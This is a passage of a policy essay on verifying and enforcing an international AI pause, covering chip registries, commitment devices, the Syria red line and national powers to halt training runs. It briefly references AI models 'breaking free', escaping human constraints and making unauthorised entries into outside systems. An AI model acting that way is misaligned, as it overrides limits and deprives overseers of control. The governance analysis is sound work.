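An International AI Agency would then set common standards for these national systems and monitor whether they meet them. It would grow out of the existing network of AI safety institutes, starting with joint tests and later adding trial inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also help countries share the benefits of the technology. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would press countries to meet the standards by allowing them to import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation.

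The plan treats chips much as safeguards treat uranium. Each chip would have a number in a registry, and auditors would trace its owners and make random checks. A data centre might also have to answer coded challenges sent to randomly chosen chips. If a chip replied too slowly, the auditor could suspect an undeclared training run without seeing what the chip was computing. Belfield adds that the supply of AI chips is more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. Each sensitive nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

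All this assumes that progress depends mainly on ever larger amounts of computation. Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training across many sites. Algorithms have since improved a great deal, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the plan's extra scrutiny would begin. An agency could lower that level, and counting chips would still be useful, but it would also need to test models directly, which is less like weighing plutonium than counting chips is.

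Another problem is that software is easy to copy. Chip controls can limit who trains a large model, but running a stolen copy takes far fewer chips than training the original. Belfield wants companies to protect their models better, and notes that in 2024 none had security good enough to stop a criminal syndicate. An agency could inspect that security before training begins, but after a theft it could do little more than warn governments.

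AI companies, not governments, own the models and most of the data centres. Private companies run nuclear plants too, but the IAEA makes the state responsible for accounting for nuclear material and letting inspectors in. Domestic law could do the same for AI, which is why Belfield starts with national regulation.

Companies would still worry about their secrets, but the nuclear record is fairly encouraging. Owners of uranium enrichment plants feared that inspectors would learn how their centrifuges worked. In the early 1980s, six countries agreed on short-notice visits to the centrifuge halls that limit what inspectors can see. Since the mid-1990s, inspectors have also wiped surfaces in the halls and analysed the dust, which can reveal undeclared enrichment without any knowledge of the centrifuges' design. AI inspectors could likewise use records of power consumption and chip activity to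 detect an undeclared training run without reading the company's code, although these records would reveal much less about what the model can do.

Small lapses can still damage trust. In May 2025, two IAEA inspectors mistakenly took some pages describing the interior of Iran's Fordow plant back to Vienna. The agency returned the pages within two weeks and said they contained nothing that compromised security, but Iran banned both inspectors anyway. If American inspectors left a Chinese AI laboratory with a few pages of notes, or Chinese inspectors left an American one with them, the host might react the same way.

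The hardest objection to copying nuclear safeguards is that they largely exempt the strongest powers. The IAEA concentrates on states without nuclear weapons. In China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, it inspects only selected facilities, under voluntary offers, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. These five countries also have vetoes in the Security Council. They could accept the system partly because it mostly restrained others. An AI agency that gave them the same exemption would miss almost every frontier model, since most of the companies that build these models are American or Chinese.

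Withholding chips would put little pressure on those two countries either, because the United States controls much of the supply and China has its own chip industry. Each could also veto action against itself if the final step were a Security Council vote. An agency modelled on the IAEA could therefore help stop a third country from building dangerous AI in secret, but its inspections of the United States and China would have to depend on a direct bargain between them, with consequences that neither could block alone.

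## Will governments act when a trigger fires?

Even a rule that no government can veto depends on governments to carry it out. When a state signs, it expects to lose little by promising to slow down. The doubtful government in the earlier example put the chance of danger at 2 per cent and the loss from slowing down at 100, so its expected loss was only 2. Once a model meets the threshold, the government faces the full loss of 100. The loss may be much larger, because a model capable enough to meet the threshold is probably also the most valuable one its companies have built. The other signatories can foresee this, so they may doubt the promise from the start.

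### Making it expensive to back out

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can make such promises believable by arranging to be worse off if they break them. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the owner would accept $16,000. The buyer can secure that price by making a binding bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then leave him worse off than walking away, so the owner has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

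Schelling also observed that the burden of a threat comes when it fails and has to be carried out, while the burden of a promise comes when it wins the other side over and has to be kept. An AI trigger contains both, since each state promises to stop its own companies and threatens to punish states that don't stop theirs.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling discussed the small American garrison in West Berlin, which could not have held off the Soviet army. But an attack would have killed American soldiers, making it very hard for a president to do nothing. The garrison made the American promise to defend the city more believable because it left the president less choice.

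### Two conditions

A state keeps an agreement if cheating would gain it less than the penalty it should expect:

gain from cheating < chance of detection × penalty

If cheating gains 10 and the penalty is 30, the chance of detection has to be more than one in three to deter it. Inspectors who catch half of all violations would be enough, but if they caught only a quarter, the penalty would have to be more than 40.

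The other states also have to impose the penalty, and the nuclear record suggests that they often delay or decline. Suppose inspectors catch 60 per cent of violations but governments punish only half of those. The state should then expect a penalty of 0.6 × 0.5 × 30, or 9, which is again less than it gains by cheating.

A second condition applies when the trigger fires. The state acts if:

harm it expects to avoid + cost of reneging > cost of acting

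One positive test raised the doubtful government's estimate of the danger to 27 per cent, so slowing down would avoid an expected 270 of the possible 1,000 in harm. If slowing down still costs 100, the government should do it even if it never promised to. But if so much of the country's income has come to depend on AI that slowing down costs 400, the government will act only if breaking its word would harm it by more than 130.

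Some evidence suggests that leaders lose public approval when they renege. In a survey experiment published in 2007, the political scientist Michael Tomz asked Americans about an imaginary president who either stayed out of a foreign crisis or threatened to intervene and then did not. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher for the empty threat. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard studied real crises and replied in 2011 that leaders usually avoid making such clear threats, and that voters care more about the policy itself than about consistency. Voters who disliked an AI pause might therefore reward a leader for breaking a promise to impose one.

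### The red line in Syria

On 20 August 2012, President Obama said that "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" being moved or used in Syria would cross a red line for the United States and change his calculus. He did not say how much use would count or how he would respond.

Reports of small attacks followed. In June 2013 the White House concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons on a small scale and killed 100 to 150 people, and it promised the opposition more support in response. An attack on 21 August clearly crossed the threshold. It used the nerve agent sarin and killed more than 1,400 people near Damascus, by the American government's estimate.

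Obama prepared to strike Syria, but on 29 August the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against taking part, and two days later Obama said he would first ask Congress for authorisation. Support in Congress looked weak, and neither chamber held a final vote. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and by mid-September Russia and the United States had agreed on a plan. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014.

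Critics say other governments learned from the episode to ignore American warnings. Obama later said he was proud of his decision, and the disarmament deal did remove far more chemical weapons than a few days of air strikes could have destroyed. But the disarmament was incomplete. In April 2017 Syrian forces used sarin again, and three days later President Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at an airbase. Trump had opposed a strike in 2013 and had not drawn the red line himself. The American decisions on using force seem to have depended more on who was president and the risks of a strike than on the promise.

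A threat can produce a bargain even if nobody carries it out. Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons while American ships were still in position to attack. A country facing a pause might likewise offer inspections or stronger security instead. An agreement should specify who can accept such an offer, because otherwise the accused government could prolong negotiations while its companies keep training AI models.

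### Changing the terms in advance

States can write an agreement so that more of them will find it worthwhile to act. In the table, which uses invented numbers, a government expects to avoid 270 of harm by slowing down and would lose 50 by breaking its word. Together these give it 320 worth of reasons to slow down, but slowing down would lose it 400, so it breaks its word unless something changes.

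| Device | How it works | New comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The pause starts by itself, so the government can escape it only by a public vote. Reneging now costs 150 | 420 against 400 |
| Domestic law | The legislature would have to repeal a statute. Reneging now costs 200 | 470 against 400 |
| Deposit | The government forfeits 100 that it paid into a fund abroad | 420 against 400 |
| Compensation | Money set aside earlier covers 100 of the losses to companies and workers | 320 against 300 |

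Each device is enough by itself here, but none would be enough alone if the cost of acting reached 500. A default and a deposit together would still be enough, because 270 + 150 + 100 = 520.

In 2011 the US Congress passed a law that would cut spending automatically if a special committee could not agree on a plan to reduce the deficit. The cuts were unpleasant enough that many people expected the parties to avoid them, but the committee failed to agree. Congress postponed the cuts by two months, and they began in March 2013, taking $85 billion out of that year's budget. That December, Congress eased them for the next two years. The default started cuts that few politicians wanted, but it did not keep them at full strength. Snapback worked in a similar way against Iran.

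A legislature can also change a law shortly before its requirements take effect. The European Union's AI Act was due to impose duties on high-risk AI systems from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*. The duties were delayed because the technical standards were not ready, and an AI company facing a pause would also have practical reasons to ask for a delay.

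Reciprocal steps reduce the risk of keeping a promise while a rival breaks it. Schelling advised people who can't trust each other to divide a large exchange into many small ones, so that each can test the other's good faith at little risk. Suppose a state would have a net gain of 200 from a pause if its rival pauses too, but would lose 400 by pausing alone. It should pause only if it thinks the chance that the rival will keep its promise is above two in three. If it can pause in four monthly steps and would see the rival cheating after the first, it risks only 100, and the chance need only be above one in three. This depends on detecting cheating within a month. The rival could also comply until the last and most valuable step, then cheat.

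The two conditions are oversimplified because they treat a government as one person weighing national gains and losses. The cost of a pause would fall mainly on a few companies with strong lobbies, and the leader who decides might leave office before the harm arrives. The conditions also depend on someone being able to punish a government that cheats. If Trump is right that whoever wins AI wins everything, the winner could ignore the penalty, and even certain detection would not deter cheating. But a government that expects a powerful model to escape its control has nothing to gain from building one secretly. Compliance may therefore depend more on what governments believe about the technology than on the size of the penalty.

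Reneging is also easier if the finding is open to dispute. Instead of openly refusing to pause, a leader can say that the trigger has not fired because the measured value is 1.97 and the threshold is 2, and the leader may be right. The independent panel in the five-state agreement makes such disputes harder, because after its vote a government that carries on has to contradict the scientists it appointed. Stronger commitments also carry a risk, since a pause that nobody can stop would go ahead even after a false alarm.

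### What governments say and what they have done

The Trump administration opposes binding international limits, and the incidents of summer 2026 have barely changed what its officials say. In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said that governments should see AI through "the lens of opportunity" rather than mainly as something to restrict, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). On 23 September, after the attack, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that there were no grounds for pausing development or limiting it through new global structures, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. Trump wrote before meeting Xi that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times.

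The administration's actions have been less uniform. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that officials were working with AI companies on confidential safety measures, while lawmakers complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy. The incident channel with China followed within days of Kratsios's speech. So if a model met an agreed threshold tomorrow, Trump might well act, but other governments would have no promise to rely on.

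Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, was already asking the new majority for AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Congress can hold hearings, demand documents and attach conditions to spending. But it would need two-thirds of both chambers to pass a law over Trump's veto. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate and a president willing to ratify it. A president can make an executive agreement without the Senate, but the next president can abandon it, as Trump abandoned the Iran deal in 2018.

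China's government sounds much more willing. It does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Officials read *Qiushi* to learn the party's thinking, so the essay probably makes it easier for them to raise the danger in negotiations.

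Still, the essay does not commit China to a policy, and China risks little by supporting UN oversight while the United States blocks it. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, reported that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China promoted, started in July with 29 signatory countries. Because China helped to design that body, it is less likely to embarrass China than foreign inspectors would be. In early November China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of a system. Those standards will be better evidence than the essay, particularly if they apply to unreleased models.

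The European Union has gone furthest in turning commitments into law, but it has also been willing to postpone those laws, as it did with the high-risk rules. Middle powers, meaning influential countries without a leading AI company of their own, have acted mostly through diplomacy. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's opening debate in September, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France used its turn as president of the Security Council to convene the meeting at which Kratsios spoke, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

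A Dutch case outside AI safety suggests what can happen when a middle power does act. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker in Nijmegen. Within days, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and carmakers worldwide began to run short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. It had an emergency power and used it quickly, but keeping the order in place did economic damage. A middle power that restricted an American or Chinese AI model under an international trigger could expect similar pressure, and would need the other signatories to share the economic losses.

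Some campaigners want governments to act at home without waiting for one another. In a statement of 24 September, Anthony Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release. He also wanted countries to hold executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, halt recursive self-improvement (AI that designs its own successors), and bar companies that can't meet basic safety requirements from their markets. These measures would give governments many of the powers they would need to act on a trigger. But Aguirre did not ask them to negotiate shared thresholds or set up an authority to verify compliance, so two countries with such laws could still disagree about when to use them. More than 60 organisations and experts have gone further, calling for a global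 moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

### Who could order a halt

A government that wanted to keep its promise might lack the legal power to do so. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of 51 Mexicans whom American states had sentenced to death without telling them of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted that the ruling created an international obligation, but held that it was not enforceable in American courts without a law from Congress, and that the president could not make it enforceable on his own. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, that August.

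If a president improvised an order to stop a training run, the courts could strike it down. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so. An AI company might comply with an unlawful order for a few weeks, but the pause would be close to voluntary because it would depend on the company's willingness to keep complying.

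The table sets out what various authorities could do.

| Authority | What it can find out | What it can stop | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | What companies share under voluntary arrangements | Congress has passed no law for halting a training run | Courts might block an improvised order |
| California, current law | Critical safety incidents | It can fine companies for breaking the law, but has no special shutdown power | Reports go to a state office, not to Washington |
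| California, proposed | More incidents, and independent test results from training onwards | Any dangerous model in an emergency, and AI research by AI above a cap | It is not yet law |
| European Union | Documents, and access to a model for evaluation | Sales and other supply of a model in the EU | It can't order a halt to training in America |
| China | What regulators and the party demand | Public AI services, and in practice probably any company's work | Outsiders can't easily confirm that an order exists or that a company obeyed it |

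California's proposals come closest to the domestic half of an automatic trigger. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. As announced, the proposals don't give a number for the cap or define an emergency, and an international agreement would have to do both.

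The Governor's office also describes two new laws that would help with measurement. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

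California's current reporting deadlines are too slow for the five-state agreement. Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute and a California State Assembly committee analysis. The invented convening rule gave governments 24 hours from discovery for every unauthorised entry into an outside system. If the US government agreed to that rule and relied on California's law to learn of incidents, it could be in breach for two weeks without knowing about the entry.

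A California state order could matter a great deal because several of the leading AI companies have their headquarters there. The state is preparing to enforce something similar to an international trigger, but it cannot sign one because the US constitution forbids states to make treaties. The federal government can sign one but opposes the idea. In December 2025 Trump also ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to California Insider's *Newsom Signs Order Requiring AI Companies to Prevent Misuse*. California could still copy an agreement's thresholds into its own law, as some states adopted climate targets after Washington left the Paris Agreement. Companies might respond by moving more of their training to data centres in other states.

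Federal proposals have dealt less directly with emergencies. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create an evaluation programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main sanction is a fine of at least $1 million a day for companies that release such a model without complying. The threshold would exclude most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Amodei's November outline is broader, since it would let the government block training and internal use as well as release. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so supporters will have to reintroduce them.

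The EU already has a procedure much like a trigger. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may then demand documents and evaluate the model, if necessary through access to its source code. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026.

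However, the Commission "may" act at every stage but never has to, and it faces no deadline. The law also largely excludes military uses and research and development before a model reaches the market. China's 2023 rules on generative AI similarly cover services offered to the public but not research inside a company. In both places the formal rules are therefore weakest where the proposed pause would apply. Beijing can make up for this with political control over its companies. In November 2020 it stopped the financial company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before it was due to take place. The Commission has no comparable way to stop work at a laboratory in San Francisco.

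An agreement could deal with much of this by requiring each state to pass the necessary law before its membership takes effect. To test the law, all five governments could order their companies to stop the named training steps for an hour once a year, on a date the inspectors choose. Little work would be lost, since companies regularly save their progress during long training runs. A government whose order failed in court, or whose company could not find the right people to carry it out, would find out before a real trigger fired. The inspectors would also see which data centres stopped.
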